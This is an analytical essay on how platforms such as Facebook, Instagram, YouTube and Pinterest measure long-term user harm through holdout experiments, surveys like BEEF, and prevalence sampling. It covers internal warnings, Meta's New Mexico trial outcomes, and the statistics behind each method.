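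YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it considered trashy or similar to tabloid journalism. Three weeks later people were watching 0.5% less, but by the three-month mark watch time had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group. Watch time had been a central measure for YouTube since 2012, when it moved from maximising clicks to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. A strict guardrail on watch time, checked at three weeks, would have blocked the change. YouTube kept it, so this is a case where a company noticed a problem and acted on it. However, the account comes from a YouTube executive, Cristos Goodrow, quoted in a business book, and it reflects well on the company.

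Researchers reported in 2013 that Bing had deliberately given some users less relevant results in an experiment. According to the passage that Sigerson and colleagues quote, these users put more effort into refining their queries, "but gradually lost confidence so they came back less frequently". This supports the existence of a long-term loss that the analysts of the original Bing bug had to assume.

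Long comparisons can also confirm the results of short ones. Several platforms keep a group of users on a feed sorted mainly by time instead of predicted engagement. These users spend much less time on the service and are less likely to return, and Cunningham and colleagues report that the difference lasts for months or years. In Twitter's version, which began in 2016, people saw about 38% fewer posts a day. They also saw "marginally abusive" posts at a rate about 8% higher than other users did, probably because the normal ranking included quality measures as well as predicted engagement. The evidence therefore supports the claim that some kinds of content attract clicks but reduce later visits, not the broader claim that ranking by engagement drives people away in the long run.

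### Fewer notifications, more varied feeds

Facebook tested the same idea on notifications. It sent one group only the relevant ones and followed that group for more than a year. Sigerson and colleagues recount that time spent on the service fell at first, but after a year was higher than in the control group. Meta's analysts published the result in 2022 and presented sending only a few notifications as the company's practice, so the company noticed this problem too and acted on it.

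A separate project at Instagram gives a plausible reason why a company can send fewer notifications without losing engagement. An older model chose notifications by how likely people were to click on them. But people who were about to open the app anyway also click, and in those cases the notification achieves nothing. This made clicks a bad proxy, whether or not the extra notifications annoyed anyone. Meta (2022) describes a model that instead estimates how much a notification changes what a person does. Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications with it and saw no decline in engagement.

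Pinterest tested badges, the small markers on an app's icon, in an experiment that lasted more than a year. Badges raised the number of daily users by 7% soon after the test began, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. A two-week test would have correctly shown an increase but overstated its size. The number of daily users doesn't measure whether the extra visits were worthwhile for the users.

In a 2026 account of how Pinterest assembles its home feed, He, He and colleagues describe making the feed more repetitive by removing the component that keeps similar images apart. People saved more images on the first day, but by the second week they were saving fewer than users with the normal feed, and their sessions had become shorter. In a test that removed one specific diversification method, time spent fell by more than 2% after the first week.

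That method, a determinantal point process, scores a set of images by how relevant they are and how much they differ from each other. If two images each have a relevance score of 1 and their similarity is s, the pair scores 1 − s². A pair with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.19, and a pair with a similarity of 0.1 scores 0.99. A system that used only relevance would score the two pairs the same. A day of saves can mislead for the same reason, because each image in a repetitive feed may be a good choice on its own.

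He and colleagues add that the problem reinforces itself, because people who see less varied content produce less varied signals, and the system learns from these to narrow the feed further. An experiment on a small group may understate this effect if the ranking model learns from all users, because most of its data still comes from people with varied feeds. The narrowing would be worse if the company removed diversification for everyone. The company caught the problem and acted on it during the test, with a lead time of days. Most teams would have found it in a normal two-week experiment if they had looked at the second week separately.

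Averages can also hide a gradual decline among some users. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes Pinterest's attempts to reward recommendations for what people do later in a session or on a later visit. In one configuration, the overall figures for the home feed improved, but longer measurement found that retention and engagement were falling among non-core users. The overall figures didn't reveal this decline because they mostly reflected the activity of heavy users.

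### Experiments in which ads did little harm

Since 2013, Facebook has shown almost no ads to a random 0.5% of its users. It assigns people to this group when they sign up and doesn't tell them. In 2022, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues used the group to test whether ads make Facebook worth less to its users (*The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, 2024). They asked 53,166 participants in 13 countries whether they would give up Facebook for a month in exchange for a sum of money. They picked each person's sum at random from nine amounts, which ranged from $5 to $100 in the United States. To keep the answers honest, they carried out a random 2% of the choices.

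The median user without ads wanted $31.95 to give up Facebook for a month, compared with $31.04 for the median user with ads. The difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −$3.06 to +$1.25). After up to nine years of exposure, ads had lowered Facebook's value to its typical user by at most about a tenth, and possibly not at all.

Five of the seven authors worked at Meta during the research, which is one reason for caution. Another is that the invitations went only to people still using Facebook, so anyone whom ads had driven away could not answer. In a presentation of *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, however, Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the two groups had been on the service for similar lengths of time, which makes it unlikely that many more people had left one group than the other. The experiment also compares almost no ads with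 the normal number, so it can't show what would happen if Facebook doubled the number.

People with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than people without them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that ads may lead people to other sites, and argue that time is a poor measure of what a service is worth. If they are right, a fall in time spent can be a false alarm. They also cite Sahni and Zhang's field experiment on a search engine, in which one group of users saw 17% fewer ads. The users who saw more ads were more satisfied.

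In the most recent experiment, *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) did not need a platform's cooperation. They recruited 1,810 Facebook users in the United States who installed a browser extension. After six weeks of observation, the extension began hiding 82% of the ads that some of these users would have seen. Their active time on Facebook rose by only 6%. An overall index of engagement rose by 0.03 standard deviations in the first six weeks of ad hiding and was 0.02 above the control group over 19 weeks, so there was no sign of the slow build-up that Pandora saw.

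With responses this weak, more ads can raise revenue in the long run too. The study puts the elasticity, the percentage change in use for each 1% change in ads, below 0.1. If it is 0.1 and a platform shows 10% more ads, time on the platform falls by 1%. If each ad still earns the same amount, revenue rises by 8.9% (1.10 × 0.99 = 1.089). This calculation leaves out users learning to ignore ads, which turned Google's gain into a loss in the earlier example. Both results can be true because this study concerns whether people stay, while Google's concerns whether they still look at the ads.

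Another arm of the browser experiment supports Google's emphasis on quality. For some users, the extension kept the number of ads the same but replaced them with ads Facebook had chosen for other people. In the long run, these users spent 13% less time on the site and read 13% less. Badly matched ads thus appear to have reduced use of Facebook by more than hiding nearly all the ads increased it. The long-run figures are uncertain, since many participants in every group had dropped out by the nineteenth week, and the extension worked only on desktop computers. Neither treatment changed how much money people wanted for giving up Facebook.

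These results weaken the case for treating a high number of ads as a warning sign in itself. On a search page or a feed with well-chosen ads, showing many ads can be harmless to users or even useful. A decline in people's response to the same ad is better evidence of harm, but a company can see it clearly only by comparing long-exposed users with newly exposed ones.

### What a holdout group cannot reveal

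A holdout compares two groups of users, so it cannot detect a change that affects both equally. Suppose a new ranking formula rewards clickbait and creators start to produce more of it. Users with the new formula visit 4% less often than before. Users in the holdout group keep the old formula but follow the same creators, and they visit 3% less often. The comparison shows a loss of about 1%, and the company may attribute the rest to the season. Cunningham and colleagues note that the long experiments with chronological feeds measured effects only on viewers, not on the people who make content or on users' friends. Publishers often say that ranking changes affect them in ways these experiments miss. Google's cookie experiments also could not show how advertisers and website owners would react.

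The Facebook ads holdout has a version of this problem. Only one person in 200 sees no ads, so nearly all of that person's friends see them. If ads make the friends post less, the ad-free group has a duller feed too, and the comparison understates the harm from ads. Effects on people who don't use the service, or on public life, are even harder to measure, because an experiment that divides up users has no unaffected society for comparison. Collis and colleagues list other effects the experiment doesn't capture, including what people gained or lost on the things they bought through ads.

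Harm that leaves usage unchanged goes undetected for a different reason. If a company compares only visits and time spent, it won't see that one group contains a higher proportion of victims. Companies can also measure other outcomes in a holdout. Twitter counted abusive posts in its chronological group, and Instagram asked its holdout group survey questions about bullying. Even then, rare harm is hard to detect. If a serious injury normally happens to 10 users in a million and a change raises this to 15, the difference in a holdout of a million people could easily be chance.

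Long holdouts also become harder to interpret over time, because companies often keep adding features to one side of the comparison. After a year, they can measure the total effect without knowing which of many changes caused it. Maintaining old versions takes engineering work, and people in the holdout miss improvements. Most changes never get a long test of their own. Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year. They could establish that at least seven platforms run some single-feature tests lasting three months or longer.

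### A proposal for audited holdouts

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), written by academic, industry and policy experts, proposes requiring platforms to continuously run holdout experiments of 12 months or more on their recommender systems. Platforms would have to publish the aggregate results and submit the experiments to an independent auditor. They would also have to disclose the metrics they use to measure long-term value to users and those they use to judge their product teams.

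Nobody knows how many long experiments found nothing, which is the worst gap in this evidence, and regular publication would help fill it. Dated records would also let outsiders see when a company first had a bad result and what it did next. A one-year experiment would have been long enough for YouTube's demotion and probably for most ad experiments. It might have been too short for Facebook's quality rules, where the only published result showing that the effect had changed sign comes from two years in.

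The weak point is the choice of what to measure. The Knight-Georgetown Institute defines long-term value by people's "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences" and lets each platform decide how to pursue it, for example through surveys or explicit choices. An auditor could confirm that a platform had assigned users at random and reported its numbers correctly, even though it might have measured only visits and minutes. The published results would then miss the same problems the company had missed. For a holdout to reveal fraud, harassment or regret, the rules would have to require platforms to measure those outcomes in both groups, which for most of these outcomes means asking people or checking what they were shown.

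## Asking users: surveys about content and experiences

Companies can ask users whether they regret what they watched or whether they received threats in the last week. In an item-level survey, a company asks randomly chosen users about one piece of content they just saw, for example whether a post was worth their time. In an experience survey, it asks them what happened to them on the service over a period, such as the last seven days. Answers to both arrive within days and can reveal harm that doesn't cause users to leave. But the company learns only about the harms its questions cover.

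### How a few answers become a score for every video

Platforms show item-level surveys for only a tiny fraction of views. Cunningham and colleagues see this as partly an advantage, because the company picks the respondents at random. By contrast, a small minority of users supply most likes and comments, and people who want to promote or bury a post can fake them. Five of the seven platforms at their workshop already used item-level surveys.

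To rank every post by survey answers, a company has to predict the answers it never collected. In January 2026, Meta described how it does this for Facebook Reels, its short videos. Every day, Facebook asks viewers in randomly chosen sessions to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video they just watched matches their interests. It weights the answers to correct for who got the question and who ignored it, then converts each one to a yes or a no. A small model learns from these answers to estimate the chance of a yes for any viewer and any video. Its inputs are the many predictions the main ranking system already makes about each viewer and video, plus some new features. Facebook then modestly boosts videos with high estimates and moves those with low estimates down.

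The predictions are weak. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its models' predictions typically have a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, so they account for about 4% of the variation (0.2² = 0.04). They can still improve a feed. If predicted and real answers both follow a bell curve, the tenth of videos with the highest predictions would get real answers about 0.35 standard deviations above average. Over billions of views, that gain is useful even if the model is wrong about many of them.

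Weak prediction is a bigger problem for detecting harm. Several platforms found that the same model's performance varied by topic (cats versus politics, for example) and by user. If a feed gets worse for a group whose answers the model predicts poorly, the predicted scores may stay level while the group's real answers fall, so a company looking for warnings should watch the raw answers.

### The questions Facebook used in its feed

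In 2020 Facebook asked users whether particular kinds of post were good for the world. According to an internal analysis that Cunningham and colleagues quote, the posts that Facebook's system spread most widely, especially the top 1 to 2% by reach, got fewer "good for the world" answers and more "bad for the world" answers than average.

That warning is less independent than it looks. Former employees have claimed that Facebook chose the question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial demotion. If a company picks a question because the answers agree with an older measure, that agreement can't confirm that either is right.

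Facebook also asked users whether a post was "worth your time". In a 15-day test in 2020, it used predicted answers when ranking political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%, a large effect for a question that doesn't mention accuracy. The figure comes from a leaked document, and Cunningham and colleagues don't report whether Facebook kept the change, so there is too little evidence to judge the case.

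In a 2022 test, Facebook used the same question as a check instead of a target. The company trained a model on mild negative feedback, such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post, and used it in ranking. "Worth your time" answers improved by 3.3%, and answers about whether posts led to useful political discussions improved by 4.3%. The prevalence of viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10%. The survey results are more convincing because the system wasn't optimized to raise them.

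Facebook used surveys both as the target for its new Reels model and to check the results. It had previously guessed people's interests with rules of thumb, and when these indicated a match, viewers agreed only 48.3% of the time. The new model raised this to 63.2%. In an A/B test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, total engagement rose by 5.2% and violations of content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta also reports better retention, but gives no figure. Even so, this report is an advance on 2024, when Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers helps retention. The case counts as caught and acted on because Meta found that its proxy was poor and replaced it.

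Optimizing for the new target can also harm some users. Cunningham and colleagues point out that diet videos may be fine for most people but could be especially harmful to someone with an eating disorder. That person could truthfully answer that the videos match their interests very well, and the system would then show them more. Better retention wouldn't rule out this harm, because compulsive users also keep coming back.

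Outside researchers have tested a platform's ranking by asking users about individual posts. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. The engagement-based ranking amplified emotionally charged tweets hostile to the other political side, which users said made them feel worse about that side. Users also did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm selected. When asked about individual tweets in their own timelines, they were 0.18 standard deviations less keen to see more of the political ones.

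Milli and colleagues also examined what would happen if Twitter ranked tweets by what users said they wanted. Users would see less angry, partisan and hostile content, but possibly more content that agreed with what they already believed. Someone worried about polarization might count that as a harm, but users wouldn't report it because they would be getting what they asked for. There is no record of what Twitter's managers knew about these preferences, so in this case too we can't tell whether the company noticed or missed a warning sign.

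### TRIPS and BEEF

Meta ran an experience survey called TRIPS (Tracking Reach of Integrity Problems Survey) on Facebook and Instagram. Staff asked people whether they had encountered problems such as bullying, nudity or impersonation, whether they had heard of others encountering them, and how bad the experience was. The survey was designed to give early warning. One of its aims, according to the team's internal pages, which Senator Blumenthal's office published in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*, was to "proactively detect sudden changes" in how common or severe a problem was.

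People could answer that they had encountered the problem in the past week, longer ago, or never. The middle option reduces over-reporting. Without it, someone who suffered something serious a month ago might say it happened in the past week just to report it.

TRIPS supplemented prevalence, the estimated share of content views that go to rule-breaking content. The two measures can give different results because people often find content harmful even when it breaks no rule. Arturo Béjar, who led Facebook's user-safety engineering until 2015 and returned as a consultant to Instagram from 2019 to 2021, cites a Facebook research presentation with data compiled in 2018. The data showed that two in five Facebook users had a bad experience in any given week. Users also rated borderline content as just as harmful as content that broke the rules.

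A much more detailed survey followed at Instagram in the summer of 2021. Staff called it BEEF, for Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework, and their slides, Instagram (2024), became public as a court exhibit. The survey covered 22 issues, from bullying and unwanted sexual advances to hacked accounts, crashes and too many ads. Each respondent got questions about five of these issues, chosen at random. If the respondent had experienced any of them in the last seven days, the system picked one and asked where it happened, who did it, how the person felt and what they did next.

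Instagram surveyed one group that used the normal app and a holdout group that did not have the changes its well-being teams had made in the first half of 2021. For issues nobody had worked on, it surveyed only the normal group. It chose a sample size large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point. For an issue that affects 10% of people, this requires about 15,000 answers per group (for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level). Since each person answered questions about only five of the 22 issues, Instagram needed about 65,000 respondents per group.

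People with the changes reported fewer disturbing images and less difficulty posting, but more worry about how Instagram used their data. The other issues Instagram compared showed no significant difference. Six months of work had therefore left most of the bad experiences in the survey about as common as before, and the company could see this within weeks of the data being ready. The survey was an unusually good test because people who exaggerate or misremember should be equally common in both groups.

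The headline result was that 51.6% of respondents had experienced at least one issue in the past seven days. Each person was asked about only five of the 22 issues, so the share who had experienced at least one of the 22 must be higher. But many of the issues are annoyances. People who complained of too many ads did so more often than people with any other complaint except political posts. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how many people were harmed, though a good one of how many had some kind of bad experience on Instagram that week.

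The answers about particular issues are more useful because they show a team where to start. Of people who had received unwanted sexual advances, 68.6% had received them in direct messages, and 93.8% said the sender was a stranger. The survey also gave the company a commercial reason to address these issues, since every one of them discouraged some people from posting. Contact by a fake account was the least discouraging, but 22.6% of those affected still said it had discouraged them at least somewhat.

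### Why the first figures for teenagers were too high

In October 2021 Béjar wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that in the previous seven days 21.8% of users aged 13 to 15 had been the target of bullying, 39.4% had felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts, and 24.4% had received unwanted advances. These figures were wrong. Béjar later explained in notes to the documents that company researchers had given him percentages of the teenagers who had at least one bad experience, not of all teenagers.

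The size of the error is easy to estimate. In that age group, Instagram found that 54.1% had experienced at least one issue, so the percentages need multiplying by about 0.541:

| Experience in the past seven days, ages 13–15 | Figure in the email | Approximate corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| Target of bullying | 21.8% | 12% |
| Felt worse because of others' posts | 39.4% | 21% |
| Unwanted advances | 24.4% | 13% |

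The correction is approximate because different people got different sets of five questions. But it fits the separate results for boys and girls of that age in Instagram's slides, where 14.4% of boys and 8.6% of girls had been bullied, and 14.6% of boys and 27.4% of girls had felt worse about themselves. For each question, the corrected figure falls between the results for boys and girls, and both results are well below the figure in the email.

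Béjar recalls that only people with a bad experience were asked their age, but according to the slides, everyone was due to get that question. It came last, and only 67.5% of respondents reached it. Even the corrected figures would be too low if teenagers who had a bad week were more likely than others to give up during the extra questions, and too high if they were more motivated to finish.

The corrected figures are still alarming, with about one in eight young teenagers receiving unwanted advances in a single week. But the mistake in the email was serious, because an executive who wanted to dismiss the warning could have pointed out that its most striking numbers were nearly twice the true ones. In 2026, Reuters reported in *Meta survey found 19% of young teen Instagram users saw unwanted nude* that nearly one in five users aged 13 to 15 had seen nudity or sexual images on Instagram that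 they didn't want to see. The wording matches a BEEF question, and a Meta spokesperson told reporters that the survey dated from 2021, so the figure probably comes from the BEEF survey.

### How far to trust an answer

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in a 2025 deposition that self-reported surveys are "notoriously problematic", Reuters reports. His criticism has some merit. Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that answers often differ significantly depending on whether a survey asks if a post angers the respondent or if it would anger other people. Researchers ask about other people because respondents can be reluctant to admit things about themselves, but the answers then measure what respondents believe about others.

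Another flaw of rating scales is that most people choose 4 or 5 out of 5. "Worth your time" is also such a low bar that it barely separates good posts from very good ones. A feed could get noticeably worse while most of its ratings stayed at 4. YouTube dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives, with "good" near the bottom of the scale and "absolutely outstanding" at the top.

These problems make it hard to say exactly how many teenagers were bullied in a week, since people differ in what they call bullying. They matter much less when a company asks two random groups the same question, or asks it every month in the same words, because a constant bias cancels out of the comparison. Mosseri's objection is also hard to reconcile with what Meta has done since. The company now ranks Reels partly by self-reported answers and cites better survey ratings as evidence that the change worked.

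Unlike item-level surveys, experience surveys don't identify the post or message behind an answer, so when a respondent reports bullying, the company can't tell from the answer alone which part of the system to change. The TRIPS team listed this among the problems it hoped to solve within two years. BEEF's follow-up questions narrowed the source to a part of the app and a type of sender, and a company could narrow it further by combining the answers with item-level surveys or its own logs.

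### Why narrow questions moved when general ones did not

Facebook asked people whether they were satisfied and how their lives were going, but the answers hardly moved when it changed its ranking. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically shift broad measures, such as well-being and political polarization, by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major ranking change, which staff later linked to angrier political content, and found no difference in well-being from a six-month holdout group. In another test of the same change, the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. These results alone would have suggested that the change was harmless or slightly good.

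Sample size explains much of this. Suppose that a change raises the share of people who receive unwanted sexual messages in a week from 10% to 11%, and that each additional victim's satisfaction falls by half a standard deviation, a large drop. Average satisfaction then falls by 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 standard deviations. A company would need about 630,000 respondents in each group to detect that reliably. It would need about 15,000 in each group to detect the rise from 10% to 11% by asking people whether they had received such messages.

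Satisfaction also depends on many things that a ranking change doesn't affect, such as whether a person's friends use the service, and well-being depends on the person's whole life. One platform at the workshop summarized the lesson as "a narrow scope works". A platform can reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers and measure the reduction, but raising teenagers' general well-being is hard. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, while general well-being did not change.

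A narrow survey can also measure severity. In a 2020 comparison with a holdout group, Instagram found that recent product changes had made bullying less severe, by victims' own account, but no less common. Staff who looked only at how many people reported bullying would have concluded that the changes hadn't helped.

A result below 0.05 standard deviations can still mean that many people were harmed. If about 16% of teenagers score badly enough on some scale to need help, and everyone's score worsens by 0.05 standard deviations, the share rises to about 17%. Among 180,000 teenagers, roughly the number who use Instagram in New Mexico each month, that is about 2,200 more who need help. The harm may also be concentrated in a few people. Cunningham and colleagues note that an average change of 1% across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them. Asking narrow questions helps only if somebody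 thought of the harm beforehand, so a company also needs a way to find out which questions to ask. Instagram built its list of 22 issues from interviews, user reports, app store reviews and other sources of complaints.

### Béjar's warning to Zuckerberg

In November 2020 Béjar and members of Instagram's well-being team proposed that the company set formal goals for reducing bad experiences, as users defined them, and measure whether its support tools helped. Instagram's leaders gave the team more resources, which led to BEEF, but they did not adopt all of the team's recommendations for regular measurement, reporting and goals.

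The results moved up the company quickly. Instagram finished collecting answers on July 8, 2021, and had clean data by September 6. Béjar raised the matter with Mosseri and two other senior executives, Sheryl Sandberg and Chris Cox. On October 5, less than three months after the last response, he wrote to Zuckerberg and copied all three.

The email, which Senator Blumenthal's office published, is mainly about the limits of enforcing content rules. Béjar wrote that 1% of people with a bad experience report it and that Instagram removes the content in 2% of those cases, which works out to two removals for every 10,000 people with a bad experience. He described a sexist comment on a post by his 16-year-old daughter that upset her deeply but was not close to breaking the rules. He wrote that Meta had done well at reducing prevalence, but that rule enforcement might address only "a single digit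 percentage" of what was harming people.

He asked for funding to find out which content caused the bad experiences and how much of it broke the rules. He also wanted features that would tell people when their behaviour was unwelcome, starting with gentle prompts for those who may not have meant harm. He did not propose stricter rules, because he thought they would catch too many innocent posts and still lag behind people's behaviour.

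Béjar himself is the main source for what the executives did next. In New Mexico he testified that Meta had put growth before safety after 2019 because of competition with TikTok, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Former Meta safety engineer testifies in Santa Fe trial*. At a separate trial in August 2026, he said that the company's culture made it "practically impossible to deliver features" that addressed such problems, and that only Zuckerberg could have changed this (Michigan Public, *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*, 2026). By his account, Meta also cut about half of the Facebook research team that did this kind of work in 2023.

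Meta disputes the general picture. Its lawyer told the New Mexico jury that the company invests in safety because it is right and good for business. In September 2024 Instagram launched Teen Accounts, which limit who can contact teenagers. This addresses the pattern of unwanted advances that BEEF had found, but it came three years after that finding and after New Mexico had sued. On the available evidence, the case belongs under "seen and overruled", although the chief witness is a critic of the company and Meta's internal replies might complicate his account.

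Meta also had a sign before BEEF that adults were reaching teenagers through its products. An internal test in June 2019 found that 26% of the people the company recommended to groomers were teenagers, according to PPC Land (2026). The BEEF survey showed how often young people experienced such contact.

### The New Mexico verdict

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023, 26 months after Béjar's email. On March 24, 2026, a jury found that the company had broken the state's consumer protection law. *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children* (Lee, 2026) reports that jurors found Meta had made false or misleading statements and had taken unfair advantage of children's inexperience. They counted 75,000 violations at $5,000 each, totaling $375 million.

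The survey was only part of the state's case. The state also relied on an undercover investigation in which agents posed as children, and jurors heard from executives, engineers, teachers and psychiatric experts. But what a company knew is central to a claim of deception, and BEEF shows what Instagram knew in 2021. Mosseri said in his deposition that the company doesn't share survey results "in general". A company that keeps such results private while describing its product as safe takes on a legal risk it wouldn't have without the survey, which unfortunately gives companies a reason not to survey their users.

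In August 2026 Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled in the second phase of the case that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance. KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico* reports that the money is for a teen mental health fund and that Meta will appeal. Together the two awards come to $942 million, about a day and a half of Meta's advertising revenue at that year's second-quarter rate. (A $25 billion order against Meta in October 2026, which AP's *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) describes, concerned privacy and content moderation on Facebook and came from a different New Mexico case.)

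The judge relied on an estimate that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 has a mental health concern that would not exist without social media. That estimate compares social media with none at all, while the experiments in which well-being hardly changed compared two versions of a feed over a few months, so the findings don't necessarily conflict. The estimate also comes from a survey of young people, so its accuracy depends on how well the analyst separated the effects of social media from everything else that makes teenagers unhappy. Meta's expert criticised the analysis, but the judge found his criticism insufficient.

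For five years, Meta must limit New Mexico teenagers to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined, stop most notifications to them at night and during school hours, and hide like counts by default. If Meta posts a bond, the five years won't run during an appeal. Hiding like counts by default matters because when it was optional, 0.72% of people chose it, according to an internal Meta document, whereas 35% left likes hidden when that was the default. Instagram's own study suggests that hiding like counts will slightly reduce negative comparison but have no detectable effect on general well-being.

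Biedscheid refused to order changes to the ranking algorithms, which he thought would probably violate the First Amendment and the federal law that protects platforms from liability for users' posts. He also refused to appoint a child safety monitor. PPC Land's detailed account of the order mentions no duty to survey teenagers about their experiences. Meta must file progress reports twice a year and improve its detection rate for child sexual abuse material by at least 5%. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness, had testified that Meta's public enforcement reports measure how well the company detects violations, not how much harm there is.

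## Random samples reviewed by people: measuring what moderation misses

Nathaniel Lubin's criticism of Meta's enforcement reports applies to the proactive rate, one of their two best-known numbers. This is the share of removed content that the company found before any user reported it, so it leaves out everything that stayed up. The other number, prevalence, includes content that stayed up. It is the share of views that went to rule-breaking content, which reviewers estimate from a random sample of what people saw, including posts that nobody had reported or suspected.

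### How a sample of views becomes an estimate

Facebook (2019) compares prevalence to air testing, in which regulators take samples to estimate the concentration of a pollutant. The company samples views, not posts, so a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post seen once. If C is the number of views an item received, and Y is 1 if it breaks a rule and 0 if it doesn't, then

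prevalence = sum of (C × Y) ÷ sum of C

A violating post that the company removes after 50,000 views counts 50,000 times, while one that it removes before anyone sees it doesn't count. The measure therefore covers violations that moderators caught late or misjudged, as well as those they never noticed.

Most views are harmless, so a plain random sample wastes nearly all of the reviewers' time. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest deals with this. Pinterest picks more of the items that have many views and a high risk score from an automated model, then gives those items less weight in the result to correct for picking them more often.

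Suppose that a service has 100 million views in a day, and its model rates 1 million of them as risky. Reviewers label 10,000 views from each group. They find 300 violations among the risky views (3%) and two among the rest (0.02%). The estimate is

(1 million × 3% + 99 million × 0.02%) ÷ 100 million ≈ 0.05%

Without the weighting, 302 violations in 20,000 labels would give a prevalence of 1.5%, thirty times too high. The two violations in the low-risk group account for about 40% of the estimate, so finding one more or one fewer would change it by a fifth. A bad risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. With the same number of labels, this kind of sampling finds 6 to 11 times as many violations at Pinterest as sampling by views alone.

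### 192,000 labels for one number

For a simple random sample of views, the number of labels needed is roughly

labels = 1.96² × prevalence ÷ margin²

If prevalence is 0.05% and the company wants to estimate it to within ±20% (0.01 percentage points) with 95% confidence, it needs to sample 3.84 × 0.0005 ÷ 0.0001² ≈ 192,000 views. The sample would contain only about 96 violations, and that small count limits the precision. At 30 seconds per view, the labelling would take 1,600 hours. Halving the margin would take four times as many labels.

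Because of this cost, prevalence is slow to give an early warning, and Dobi and colleagues say that human review allowed only monthly or quarterly measurements. Pinterest now has a language model label the sample against the written policy, at about 5% of the former cost per label, and human experts check some of the labels. Pinterest has measured prevalence daily for over a year, and an employee gets an alert when the weekly figure changes by more than a set threshold. In three typical policy areas, the system can reliably detect weekly changes of 5 to 6.5%. But Pinterest keeps the actual levels confidential, and Dobi and colleagues don't describe any specific harm that an alert revealed, so there is no case to classify.

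Labelling errors are a bigger problem for rare violations than for common ones. If the labeller recognises a share r of violations and wrongly flags a share f of harmless content, then

measured prevalence = r × true prevalence + f × (1 − true prevalence)

If 0.05% of views contain violations, a labeller who recognises 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 2,000 harmless views would report a prevalence of 0.095%, nearly twice the true figure. Slightly stricter reviewer training could therefore look like a large increase in harmful content.

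Labelling a fresh sample for every A/B test would cost too much. *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (2026) describes how staff at Pinterest instead sort content into buckets by risk score, estimate each bucket's prevalence from one labelled sample, and then count the views each bucket gets in each version of the product. The results closely matched the reference estimates in several large tests, which makes prevalence practical as a guardrail metric. But if a change attracts a new kind of violation that the model scores as safe, the old bucket estimates will miss it, a weakness common to surrogates.

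### Facebook's 97% and its 3 to 5%

In October 2021, *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, by the company's head of integrity (Rosen, 2021), put the proactive rate for hate speech at over 97%, up from 23.6% when Facebook first published it. Employees had produced much less flattering figures, which became public through documents that Frances Haugen copied before leaving the company. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which carries the opening of a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that in mid-2019 a senior engineer estimated that the automated systems removed posts that generated 2% of the views of hate speech. In March 2021 another team put the share at 3 to 5%, and at 0.6% for violations of the rules on violence and incitement. CBS News' *Whistleblower* quotes that study as saying Facebook might act on "as little as 3-5% of hate".

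Both sets of numbers can be correct. If people post 1,000 hateful messages and the company removes 40, of which it found 39 by itself, the proactive rate is 97.5% even though 960 messages stay up.

A company can also raise the proactive rate by handling fewer user complaints. Suppose it used to remove another 40 messages because users complained, for a total of 80 removals and a proactive rate of 49%. If it stops reading those complaints, the rate doubles while the number of removals halves. The Journal reports that in 2019 Facebook cut the time reviewers spent on hate-speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints, which made its AI look more successful than it was. This is harmful optimization of a safety statistic, whether or not anyone intended it.

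Facebook spokesman Andy Stone responded that the internal percentages covered removals by AI but not other measures, such as ranking a flagged post lower, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Said to Inflate AI Takedown Rates for Hate Speech*. Rosen argued that the company removes a post automatically only when it is confident, because a lower threshold would also catch people describing or condemning hate speech. He conceded that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and asked critics to judge the company by prevalence, which had fallen by almost half in three quarters, to 0.05%.

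That is a reasonable defence of prevalence, but Facebook's chief executive had used the weaker kind of number in public. The Washington Post (2021) reports that Zuckerberg told Congress in 2020 that the company removed 94% of the hate speech it found, while its researchers estimated that it removed less than 5% of all hate speech. Few listeners would have noticed that the 94% figure excluded hate speech the company had not found.

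By Facebook's own account, the fall in prevalence is a case where the company caught a problem and acted on it. The engineer's 2019 warning is harder to classify. He or she wrote that without a major change in strategy the company would struggle to get beyond 10 to 20%, but the published excerpts don't show whether anyone who could change the strategy read the note.

### One view in 2,000

A prevalence of 0.05% means one violating view in every 2,000. A user who sees 2,000 posts a week can therefore expect to see one violating post, and the chance of seeing at least one is

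1 − (1 − 0.0005)^2000 ≈ 63%

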